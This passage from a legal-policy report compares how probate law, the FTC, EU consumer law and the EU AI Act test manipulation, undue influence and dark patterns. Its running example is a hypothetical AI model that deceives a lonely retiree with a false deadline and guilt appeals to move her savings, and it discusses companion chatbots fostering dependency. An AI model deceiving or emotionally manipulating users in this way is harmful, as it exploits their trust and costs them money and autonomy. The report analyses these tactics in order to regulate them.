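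Those figures are suggestive, but they cannot establish bias by themselves, because reported decisions are a small and unusual part of all disputes. Carers and new friends who inherit may also have applied improper pressure more often than sons and daughters, in which case wills that favour them should fail more often. Leslie's better evidence is the reasoning in opinions such as Gaines.

Ray Madoff's *Unmasking Undue Influence* (1997), as Spivack summarises it, goes further and argues that the doctrine exists to keep wealth in families and is legitimate only if that goal is worthwhile. Spivack would abolish the doctrine for wills, and tests this view on a case that seems to count against it. Roger Jacobs befriended Rose Lakatosh, an isolated elderly woman in Pennsylvania, and obtained a power of attorney from her. She made a will, drafted by his second cousin, that left him all but $1,000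 of her $268,000 estate. Jacobs used the power of attorney to move more than $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend while Lakatosh lived in squalor. The court rejected the will.

Spivack replies that the doctrine did nothing for Lakatosh while she was alive, that it benefited relatives who had abandoned her, and that the will could have failed on other grounds. Even if it had not, Spivack would abolish the doctrine and let Jacobs inherit. That is a lot to accept, and the doctrine's failure to protect Lakatosh in her lifetime is a reason to intervene earlier, not to let Jacobs inherit. Spivack's complaint that the doctrine is vague is harder to answer. An English judge held in 1868 that people may appeal to a testator's affection, gratitude or pity but may not apply pressure that overpowers the testator's volition. As Spivack notes, using guilt could count as either.

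*Undoing Undue Influence* (Boyle, 2024) proposes keeping the doctrine but stopping courts from examining the influenced person's vulnerability, to reduce judicial subjectivity. In a case like Gaines, this would end the speculation about how illness affected the woman's mind, but not the court's disapproval of her partner or her will.

### Is the bias still there?

David Horton and Reid Weisbord looked for family bias in more recent court files. They describe their method in *The New Undue Influence*, an ACTEC Foundation podcast about their 2024 article of the same name. They collected 6,817 probate and trust matters from California and found 175 trial-level disputes over undue influence. Of these, 121 settled and only nine reached a verdict. California judges must approve most estate settlements, so the agreements often appear in the public file. Horton and Weisbord could read the terms of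 57 settlements.

The researchers calculated a success rate for each case by dividing the amount the challenger received by the amount that winning at trial would have brought. A challenger who settled a $400,000 claim for $100,000 would score 25 percent. The researchers found no meaningful link between the results and the parties' relationships to the deceased, and challengers from the family did no better than outsiders.

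Success rates did differ by the kind of claim. California now has special presumptions against certain beneficiaries, such as carers and the lawyers who drafted the will, and it allows claims for elder abuse and double damages. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, challengers who used these newer laws had an average success rate of 51.9 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for those who relied on the traditional doctrine alone. The laws may have strengthened their cases, but people with stronger evidence may also have been more likely to use them.

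The *Jotwell* review overstates the study by treating it as a statistical disproof of the theory that courts protect families. The files came from only two counties, Alameda and San Francisco, and a moderate bias could go undetected in only 57 settlements. The nine verdicts, of which challengers won one, are weak evidence of how judges reason. The settlements are indirect evidence about judges, because lawyers bargain with a likely verdict in mind. If judges in those counties strongly favoured relatives, relatives should have been able to hold out for more. The study is therefore good evidence against a large bias in those counties today, but it cannot show that Leslie misread the cases of the 1980s.

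### What can an expert add?

Judges who do not want to rely on their own sense of what a proper will looks like can hear from a psychiatrist or psychologist. In a 1995 survey cited by Plotkin and colleagues, 84 percent of 119 American probate judges said expert testimony on undue influence was somewhat or extremely influential.

If the person is alive, an expert can test memory and attention and use standard scales to rate how much help the person needs with daily life. Emotional dependency is harder to assess, and one useful question is whether the person could say no to the alleged influencer. If the person has died, the expert has to work from medical records, which rarely include an assessment from around the time of signing.

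Plotkin and colleagues think experts should say most about vulnerability, less about apparent authority, even less about tactics, and nothing about whether the result was fair. In Frank's case, a psychiatrist could explain how painkillers and a fear of losing his carer might have affected him, but would have no special knowledge of Dale's phone calls or the value of the house. Other guidance conflicts with this. A handbook from the American Bar Association and the American Psychological Association encourages psychologists to look into relatives' motives, and a task force of the International Psychogeriatric Association wants experts to review the person's history of making wills.

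Checklists for undue influence include Quinn's SODR model, which covers the victim's susceptibility, the influencer's opportunity and disposition, and the result, and the psychogeriatric task force's list of red flags. But Plotkin and colleagues reported that, as of 2016, nobody had empirically validated any instrument for measuring undue influence or vulnerability to it. To validate one, researchers would need cases in which they already knew whether undue influence had occurred. Court verdicts are a poor substitute, because a judge may have reached the verdict with help from an expert who used the same checklist.

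## When do American consumer regulators have to show that anyone was misled?

Joan's lawsuit over Frank's house would concern one gift, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, usually judges messages that a company has sent to millions of people. The agency will never hear from most of them. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC tests for unfairness and deception separately.

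### Deception is a matter of likelihood

The FTC (1983) set out its deception test in a letter to Congress. To count as deceptive, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do about a product. The Commission does not have to show that anyone was misled.

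A company is liable if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, but not for every misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If the company aims its message at a particular group, the Commission considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. For instance, an exaggerated claim about a cure may mislead terminally ill people more easily than others.

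The materiality test includes an outcome, since the letter describes injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept". But the Commission can predict that outcome from the message without measuring anything, and it often presumes materiality. It does so for express claims, for implied claims that the seller meant to make, and for claims about matters such as health, safety and cost.

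Ruth's assistant would probably fail this test, leaving aside which agency polices investment funds. The Friday deadline is a false express claim that buyers would care about, so it would not matter whether Ruth moved her money. The remark that it would be sad if she did not trust the assistant is harder to fault under the test, because it makes no claim about the fund that could be false.

### Unfairness requires an injury

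The FTC can challenge emotional pressure that involves no false claim only as an unfair practice, if at all. Under the policy that the FTC (1980) described to two senators, a practice is unfair if it causes a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into the statute in 1994, in a form that also covers likely injuries. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health. Small losses to many people can count, but emotional distress ordinarily does not.

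Two of these requirements concern outcomes, while the one about whether people could have avoided the injury also concerns the process. The Commission wrote that it was trying to stop sellers from creating or exploiting obstacles to free choice, not to second-guess consumers' decisions. It cited servicemen who dismantled home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners paid for parts or services, and a dance studio whose sales teams would not let customers leave the room until they signed. It also cited "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers", such as cancer patients offered fraudulent cures. But the Commission admitted that undue influence is difficult to define in advertising, and said it would act only against coercive-like practices that caused significant injury.

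The Commission once also listed a purely process-based ground, whether conduct was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous. It dropped this ground in 1980, explaining that it had never relied on it alone and that truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy anyway. The Commission had also faced political pressure. In a speech on the history of unfairness, the FTC (2003) recalled that it had alarmed Congress in the 1970s by trying to legislate against perceived violations of public policy. As a result, the Commission cannot ban a guilt trip solely because it is unethical.

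### When is the advertisement enough?

Deception cases get difficult when an advertisement is literally true but seems to imply something false. Much like an auditor with a transcript, the Commission must then decide whether a trained reader can tell what the message conveys or whether someone has to ask the audience.

In its Thompson Medical opinion (*Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, 1984), the FTC considered this question for a series of advertisements for Aspercreme, a rub for arthritis pain that contained no aspirin. In the first television advertisement, a woman held two aspirin tablets and invited viewers to imagine "the strong relief of aspirin right where you hurt". The tablets then turned into a tube of Aspercreme. The FTC decided from the advertisement alone that it implied the cream contained aspirin.

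A print advertisement was less clear. Its headline said that there had always been aspirin and that now there was Aspercreme. This could mean that Aspercreme was a different drug or just a new way of applying aspirin. Nobody had surveyed readers, and each side's marketing expert offered an opinion without much evidence. The agency's lawyers had the burden of proof, so the Commission could not find that the advertisement made the claim.

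Later television advertisements mentioned a "non-aspirin pain reliever" partway through, while repeating the name Aspercreme four to six times. The Commission would not judge these just by viewing them either, but three surveys of one advertisement persuaded it that some reasonable viewers still thought the cream contained aspirin.

The Commission also criticised the trial judge for asking whether individual words and images in the advertisements implied aspirin. This approach led him to find an aspirin claim in a print advertisement that twice described the ingredient as non-aspirin. The Commission looked instead at the *net impression*, the overall message that people take away. A reviewer who flags tactics one sentence at a time could easily make the same mistake.

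Kraft later argued that the Commission should always need outside evidence to find that an advertisement implies a claim. Kraft had advertised its cheese slices as made from five ounces of milk each, in commercials that stressed children's need for calcium. The milk claim was true, but processing removed about 30 percent of the calcium. The Commission relied on its own viewing of the commercials to find that they implied each slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk.

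In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the Commission's decision against Kraft. Judge Flaum held that the Commission may rely on its own reasoned analysis to identify an implied claim if the claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". Implied claims range from obvious to barely discernible, and the Commission doesn't need a survey to recognise the obvious ones. But Flaum found the policy argument for making outside evidence the norm compelling.

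Kraft also argued that the false claim made no difference to sales, because only 1.7 percent of respondents in a survey said they would stop buying the slices if they knew about the lost calcium. Under a strict outcome test this would have been a serious defence, although such a survey is a poor way to find out why people bought the slices in the first place. The court was satisfied with evidence that buyers cared about calcium (71 percent rated it extremely or very important) and that Kraft kept running the advertisements despite repeated warnings. One executive had wanted to keep the wording because sales were growing.

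### What a control group adds

The Aspercreme surveys were *copy tests*, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what it told them. In one, commissioned by Thompson's lawyers, shoppers watched the commercial twice. About 3 percent said aspirin when interviewers asked them to name the ingredient, but 22 percent said yes when asked directly whether the product contained aspirin.

Some of those people were probably guessing or inclined to say yes to anything, so the interviewers asked the same question about two other rubs. Six percent said yes for Ben-Gay and under 5 percent for Mentholatum. Subtracting the 6 percent leaves 16 percentage points that are hard to explain by guessing or a tendency to say yes.

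The Commission concluded that the commercial had caused the belief, but this design cannot establish that. Every shopper had seen the same commercial, and some may already have assumed that a cream called Aspercreme contained aspirin. A stronger test would randomly assign people to watch either the original commercial or a version with the disputed feature changed. If 22 of 100 people who saw the original said the cream contained aspirin, compared with 9 of 100 who saw a version with a neutral brand name, the estimated effect of the name would be 13 percentage points. Viewers' earlier beliefs about creams in general would affect both groups about equally, so they would largely cancel out.

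The gap between 3 and 22 percent also shows how much the result depends on the question asked. Thompson's consultant called the direct question flawed and left it out of a second survey, but the Commission suspected that he dropped it because the answers were unfavourable. Andrews and Maronick (1995) found that outside evidence was becoming more important in FTC cases, even though the law does not strictly require it. Even a good copy test only measures what people understood, and can't show whether that understanding led any of them to buy the product.

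### Competitors usually need a survey

A business can sue a rival over false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal trademark and advertising law. It need not prove that a literally false claim confused anyone, but it usually must do so for a claim that is true but misleading, and the standard way is a survey. *Implied Claims and Communication Surveys* quotes an appeals court's view that a judge's own reaction to an advertisement is "at best not determinative and at worst irrelevant". If the words necessarily imply the false message, however, judges can still decide for themselves.

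Flaum justified the difference by pointing to the Commission's greater experience with deceptive advertising. Kraft had argued that most commissioners arrive with little knowledge of advertising and soon leave. Another reason to require more evidence from competitors is that they gain when a rival has to withdraw an advertisement, whether or not it misled anyone. Auditors of AI systems have neither the Commission's legal authority nor its decades of cases, so the Lanham Act rule may suit them better for ambiguous messages.

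### The Amazon Prime case

In June 2023 the Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it had used the design of its website to enroll millions of people in Prime, its paid membership scheme, without their consent and to make it hard for them to leave. The Commission relied on Section 5 and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which covers subscriptions that renew automatically. The act requires sellers to disclose the main terms before taking billing information, get the customer's informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. These requirements govern the process, so the Commission can prove a breach without showing how many people misunderstood.

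According to the complaint, shoppers at checkout struggled to find the option to buy without joining Prime, and some buttons did not make clear that they would start a membership. To cancel online, members had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon employees called this process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Designs like these, which steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make, are called *dark patterns*.

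There was also evidence that the designs affected customers' behaviour. Business Insider had reported in 2022, from internal documents, that Prime cancellations fell by 14 percent at one point after Amazon introduced Iliad, and that clearer sign-up pages reduced enrolment when Amazon tried them. Neither finding directly measures how many people joined or stayed by mistake, since a clearer page may also put off some who would have been happy with Prime. The Commission's complaint alleged that managers slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier, because those changes hurt profits. In documents that came out before trial, employees described "subscription driving" as "a bit of a shady world".

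In September 2025, days before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 act by taking customers' billing information before disclosing the terms. The parties settled in the first week of the trial, so the jury never decided whether the designs had misled people. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, but it agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, and make cancelling as easy as joining.

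People who had joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period were to receive automatic refunds of up to $51. Others who had used it a little more could file a claim that they had joined unintentionally or had tried and failed to cancel. Someone who pays for free delivery and hardly ever uses it probably did not mean to join, so low use is a rough proxy for whether they would have joined without the disputed pages. The judge had found a violation from the order in which Amazon showed its pages, but the parties needed evidence about outcomes to decide who should get money back.

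### Which designs work?

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz had already measured the effects of such designs in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They offered nearly 2,000 American adults a dubious identity-theft protection plan. When people could simply accept or decline, about 11 percent accepted. About 26 percent accepted a mild version, in which the accept button included the word "recommended" and declining took extra steps. In an aggressive version, people who tried to decline also had to sit through screens of information with a countdown timer, and about 42 percent accepted. Only the aggressive version made people angry, so a company could use mild dark patterns with little risk of backlash.

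A second experiment tested individual tactics. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked particularly well, while messages telling people to act now did not raise acceptance. A reviewer who gave every tactic the same weight would have misjudged these designs. The result for urgent messages does not show that Ruth's Friday deadline was harmless, because a stranger's message in an online survey is very different from three weeks of conversation.

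Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to mild dark patterns. In *Dark Patterns and Consumer Vulnerability* (2025), however, Amit Zac and colleagues found that dark patterns affected people across all groups, with only weak evidence that income, education or age made much difference. Requiring people to enter payment details reduced some of the effects but did not remove them. If these findings hold up, regulators should be wary of assuming that only obviously vulnerable people need protection.

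### The Commission and AI chatbots

The Commission's first chatbot cases were about how companies advertised their products. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. This was an ordinary deception case, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. In September 2025 the Commission turned to chatbots' effects on users, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and monitor the harmful effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

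The Commission has also used the idea of deception against state regulation. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, it warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

On 30 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive acts. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of about 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The topics reported by then did not include manipulation in conversation.

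The Commission's usual methods would be hard to apply to a case about manipulation. People who saw Aspercreme's advertising all saw the same few commercials, so researchers could show one to a panel and ask what it meant. A chatbot writes something different to each user, and a message that seems harmless alone may depend on what came before it. The 1983 policy allows the Commission to consider a whole "course of dealing", which could cover Ruth's three weeks of conversations. But a panel that read them in an afternoon would not have Ruth's reasons for trusting the assistant.

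## How does European consumer law combine banned tactics with likely effects?

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the European Union's nearest equivalent to Section 5 of the FTC Act, but unlike Section 5, it lists forbidden sales tactics. It governs how traders treat consumers before, during and after a sale, and each member state enforces it through its own courts and authorities. Its three layers are a list of banned tactics, rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and a general clause covering other unfair practices.

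### The three layers

The blacklist in Annex I now has more than forty entries. These practices are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority only has to show that the trader did what an entry describes. One entry bans trying to get an immediate decision by falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time. If Ruth lived in Lyon, the Friday deadline would very probably fall under it, even if she had phoned her daughter and kept her money. Another entry bans telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. This covers only a narrow kind of guilt trip, and would not include the assistant's remark that it would be sad if Ruth did not trust it.

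A trader who invents a deadline breaks the rule even though urgent messages had no effect in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. Banning a lie does little harm, even if the lie turns out not to work. Banning every appeal to fear or sympathy would do more harm, which may be why the entries on the list of banned tactics are so specific.

The second layer covers misleading and aggressive practices. A trader misleads by giving false information, by presenting true information deceptively, or by leaving out something that consumers need to know. A practice is aggressive if the trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs, or is likely to significantly impair, consumers' freedom of choice. In either case, the practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, the consumer to take a *transactional decision* that they would not otherwise have taken.

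The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads "transactional decision" broadly. In Trento Sviluppo (2013), an Italian supermarket advertised a cheap laptop that a customer could not find in the shop. The Court held that deciding to enter a shop is a transactional decision, as is deciding to buy, so a trader can distort such a decision without selling anything.

The general clause covers practices that fit neither of the other layers. An authority must show that the trader fell short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, and that the practice is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. Under all three layers, an authority can ban a practice without proving that the trader meant harm or that anyone lost money.

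### Undue influence without a suspicious gift

The directive uses the term "undue influence" differently than English judges do in cases about gifts. Article 2(j) defines it as "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

The gift cases do not require pressure. Article 2(j) does, so if Mrs Osborn had been a trader, she would probably have had a good defence under it. The directive also has no equivalent of the presumption that put the burden of proof on her. But a consumer authority can stop a sales method before anyone has signed.

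Article 9 sets out what to consider when deciding whether a trader used harassment, coercion or undue influence:

- the timing, place, nature and persistence of the practice
- threatening or abusive language or behaviour
- exploiting a misfortune or circumstance that the trader knows about and that is serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement
- onerous obstacles for consumers who want to cancel or switch
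- threats to do something that the trader cannot legally do.

All of these concern the trader's conduct or the consumer's situation. Unlike California's four factors, they do not include whether the resulting deal was fair.

Three weeks of evening messages to Ruth would count as persistence. Her loneliness would count only if it is serious enough to impair her judgement and the trader knows about it. She has told the assistant a lot about her life, but it is debatable whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed.

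In Orange Polska (2019), the Court of Justice considered how much pressure amounts to undue influence. The Polish phone company let customers order a contract online or by telephone, then sent a courier with the documents, who waited while they decided whether to sign. Poland's consumer authority considered this an aggressive practice because customers could not read the terms in peace.

The Court held that the method was not always aggressive. It did not become aggressive merely because Orange had not sent each customer the full terms in advance, provided that the customer had been able to read them before the visit. It would become aggressive if the company or the courier put pressure on customers that significantly impaired their freedom of choice, for example by making them uncomfortable or confusing their thinking. The Court's examples included warning customers that they would get worse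 terms if they delayed, and a courier saying that his employer might give him a bad evaluation if the customer did not sign.

A waiting courier creates some pressure even without speaking, and many people would sign just to be polite. The Court nevertheless looked for further conduct by the trader or courier. Undue influence under the directive is therefore largely a test of tactics, though an authority must still link the tactic to a likely effect on the consumer's decision.

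### Would it have changed the average consumer's mind?

A court decides whether a practice is likely to distort a decision by considering how the *average consumer* would react, meaning a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The directive's preamble states that this test "is not a statistical test" and leaves national courts to use their own judgement about the typical reaction.

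Courts may still look for evidence. In Gut Springenheide (1998), which predates the directive, a German company sold eggs under a label that advertised six kinds of grain, although these made up only 60 percent of the hens' feed. The Court of Justice held that national judges can normally decide for themselves how the average consumer would understand such a label, but may commission a survey or an expert report if they find this particularly difficult. The American court took a similar approach to Kraft's cheese advertisements.

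Measuring a design's effect on sales may not settle whether it is likely to impair consumers' choices. Suppose a travel website tests two booking pages on 20,000 visitors, and 9 percent buy insurance on a page with a confusing refusal button, compared with 5 percent on a page with a clear one. If the site assigned visitors at random, the confusing button raised sales by about 4 percentage points. The company could argue that the typical visitor was unaffected, since 91 percent did not buy insurance. The authority could reply that a design that nearly doubles sales is likely to impair choice. The directive sets no percentage that would settle the argument, and it does not require an experiment before the authority can condemn the page.

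Lawyers also disagreed for years about how rational this imaginary consumer was. The question reached the Court of Justice in Compass Banca (2024). Between 2015 and 2018, the Italian lender offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. The insurance was optional, but Italy's competition authority thought that presenting the two together could make customers believe they had to buy it. The authority considered the practice aggressive and wanted the bank to leave seven days between the signing of the two contracts. When the bank challenged the decision, an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was the perfectly rational figure of classical economics or someone with ordinary human limits.

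The Court of Justice held that the average consumer can be subject to cognitive biases, including framing, in which the way someone presents a choice affects the decision. But it required an authority to establish that, in the particular circumstances, the practice is likely to distort the behaviour of a reasonably attentive person. The Court also held that selling loans and insurance together is not always aggressive or unfair. If an authority finds such a practice unfair, it may require a reasonable period for reflection between the signing of the two contracts, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

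The ruling gives experiments like Luguri and Strahilevitz's a clearer use in court. An authority can cite them to show that a similar design changed the choices of ordinary adults, since general evidence that people have biases is not enough.

The directive has a separate rule for vulnerable groups. A court considers the average member of a clearly identifiable group if the group is particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. Ruth's age might bring her under the rule, but her growing reliance on the assistant does not fit it well. A law based on fixed groups will tend to miss this kind of weakness. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, call such weaknesses "emergent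 vulnerabilities" because they develop through the conversations and nobody can fully specify them beforehand.

### What the United Kingdom kept and changed

The United Kingdom put the directive into national law in 2008 and kept those rules after leaving the EU. In April 2025 it replaced them with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The act keeps the blacklist, the average-consumer standard, the likely-effect test for misleading and aggressive practices, and essentially the same definition of undue influence.

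The UK Parliament added fake reviews to the blacklist. It also made it unfair to omit certain important information from an invitation to purchase, such as compulsory fees in the total price, even if the omission would not have affected anyone's decision. British authorities previously had to show a likely effect in such cases, so part of the law has moved from a test of predicted outcomes to a pure process test.

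The act also covers vulnerability that comes from a person's circumstances, which would make it easier to take account of Ruth's isolation. The Competition and Markets Authority, the main British consumer regulator, can now decide without going to court that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

EU legislators may soon make similar changes. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. The regulation would keep the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the blacklist, and add rules for digital services. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. If they adopt the proposal, the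 rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

The proposal would extend both the blacklist and the likely-effect test. Ten more design practices would be unfair in all circumstances, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that many of these are already illegal but spread because regulators had to prove unfairness through complicated assessments of each case. This is a good argument for blacklisting practices that are easy to describe. Because lists go out of date, the proposal would also let the Commission add new designs without waiting for a new law.

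For designs not on the list, Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise to materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this wording comes from the Digital Services Act, whose earlier ban covers only online platforms. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. A court might still have to decide whether a chatbot's messages are part of the "interface". If they are not, it would have to judge the assistant's appeal to Ruth's guilt under the older rules on aggressive practices.

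The proposal also rewrites the definition of vulnerable consumers. Alongside disability, age and credulity, it would include any misfortune or "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", a phrase taken from the list in Article 9 of the directive. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, is more critical, pointing out that money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure, and that companies can detect these states and adapt to them. The gravity requirement looks like a serious obstacle to protecting people in these states. A recent bereavement would probably meet it, but a quiet evening alone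 probably would not, even though Ruth's assistant could take advantage of either.

Another part of the proposal covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the term "addictive design" had not appeared in the operative text of EU legislation before this proposal and a recent one on child safety. Companies would mostly have to let users turn such features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Business groups still think the whole package goes too far. *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape*, a statement from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the burden on companies disproportionate.

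According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), the Commission also asked during the preparations for views on reversing the burden of proof when consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty getting the information they need to prove wrongdoing. In a policy brief, the DSA Observatory (2026) argued for a reversal because companies can hide unfair practices in the architecture of their services. Lord Justice Lindley gave a similar reason for the presumption in Allcard, that the secrecy of the influence makes it impossible to prove. The directive already lets courts require traders to substantiate their factual claims. That would help with the Friday deadline, since the company would have to show that the offer really closed. It would not help much with a system that had learned when Ruth was most likely to agree, because such a system need not make a factual claim.

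### Reading a companion's messages under these rules

Some transcripts from companion chatbots, marketed for ongoing friendship or romance, show how these rules might apply to AI. In 2026 DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the French university SciencesPo, worked with BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, to test Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI using profiles of vulnerable users in a range of situations. They found that Replika had strong safeguards but fostered dependency, and that Character AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections. They also found that My AI restricted some features for young people but still raised concerns.

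One user asked Replika whether it would like to be their girlfriend. It replied that it would love to and had "thought about asking you the same thing". No blacklist entry clearly covers this reply. The closest may be the ban on creating the false impression that a trader is not acting for business purposes, but most users know that a company runs the app.

The reply could count as misleading, since Replika had presumably not been wondering whether to ask. An authority would then need to show that the average user, or the average member of a vulnerable group, was likely to be deceived and to make a different decision as a result. This would be easier to prove if the app went on to offer a paid upgrade. Otherwise, the only decision may be to keep chatting. The Digital Fairness Act would state explicitly that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues describe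 this as a clarification of how the existing law is now interpreted.

A warm reply isn't aggressive, because it puts no pressure on anyone. Making the user feel guilty for trying to leave would put pressure on them. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique lists guilt, displays of neediness and fear of missing out among the techniques in reported incidents. A companion that a user depends on might also have power over them. Orange Polska's courier had much less power over customers, and the Court still thought that an appeal to their sympathy could be undue influence.

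The tests are good evidence of what the products wrote to people with particular profiles. They are weaker evidence that Replika fosters dependency, because testers playing a role cannot show how many real users become dependent, or whether those users would have been just as lonely without the app. This gap need not defeat a case under the directive, because an authority can infer a likely effect from the design and the messages. The clinic still concluded that the directive is too outdated to protect people well online, and that the AI Act's ban on manipulation is of limited use for companions.

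The Commission's child safety proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, would require providers of AI companions that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The same duty would apply to many general chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for a harm that may only emerge over time. A judge can predict a shopper's reaction to a misleading label much more easily than the effect of six months of conversation on a lonely fourteen-year-old.

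## Which test do laws written for AI apply?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans manipulative AI systems only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. In 2026, New York banned a list of chatbot behaviours towards children, whatever their effect. Several other American states are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, under consumer laws that do not mention AI.

### The AI Act's two bans

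Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems for certain practices in the EU. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Both have applied since February 2025.

| Element | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. |
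| **Objective or effect** | It materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently, or it aims to do so. | It materially distorts behaviour, or aims to do so. |
| **Harm** | This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group. | This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or another person. |

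According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a regulator must establish all three of these elements, as well as a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

The method is a matter of process, while the distortion and the harm are outcomes, though they need not have happened yet. If a developer builds an assistant to push savers into ruinous investments, its objective satisfies the distortion element and the likely losses satisfy the harm element, so a regulator could act before anyone loses money. If nobody designed the assistant to do this, the regulator has to rely on its effect, and failed attempts seem to count for less.

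The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully" in its text. The Commission's guidelines note that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because those techniques earn rewards during training.

If Ruth lived in the EU, the false Friday deadline could count as a deceptive technique. A regulator would then have to show that it led her to move money she would otherwise have left alone. Harm would be the hardest element to prove, because Ruth still owns $40,000 worth of a real fund. If the fund's fees are 2 percentage points a year higher than a cheap alternative's, she loses about $800 a year. That may not be significant harm to one person with $80,000 in savings. But 10,000 customers in the same position would together lose $8 million a year, and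 a regulator could argue that Article 5(1)(a) covers this as harm to a group.

The exploitation ban is unlikely to help Ruth. The guidelines apply it to systems that target older people with scams by exploiting their reduced cognitive capacity, but nothing suggests that Ruth, a retired bookkeeper, has trouble with figures. Under the guidelines, loneliness also doesn't count as a "social or economic situation", because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may break the manipulation ban.

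### Examples on each side of the line

The guidelines give the example of a wellbeing chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits that instead exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water. If some users can be expected to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, the chatbot breaks the manipulation ban, whatever its provider intended. A companion app may also break this ban if it uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which could lead to harm as serious as suicidal behaviour. Examples under the exploitation ban include a toy that praises children for increasingly risky challenges and a system that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor neighbourhoods.

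The guidelines' examples of permitted systems include a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel stressed and uncomfortable while they quit, but the Commission does not consider this significant harm, since it is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The chatbot uses a forbidden technique and changes people's behaviour, but it is lawful under Article 5 because the third element, significant harm, is missing. Another permitted example is a music service that detects users' moods and recommends matching songs, while avoiding too many depressing ones.

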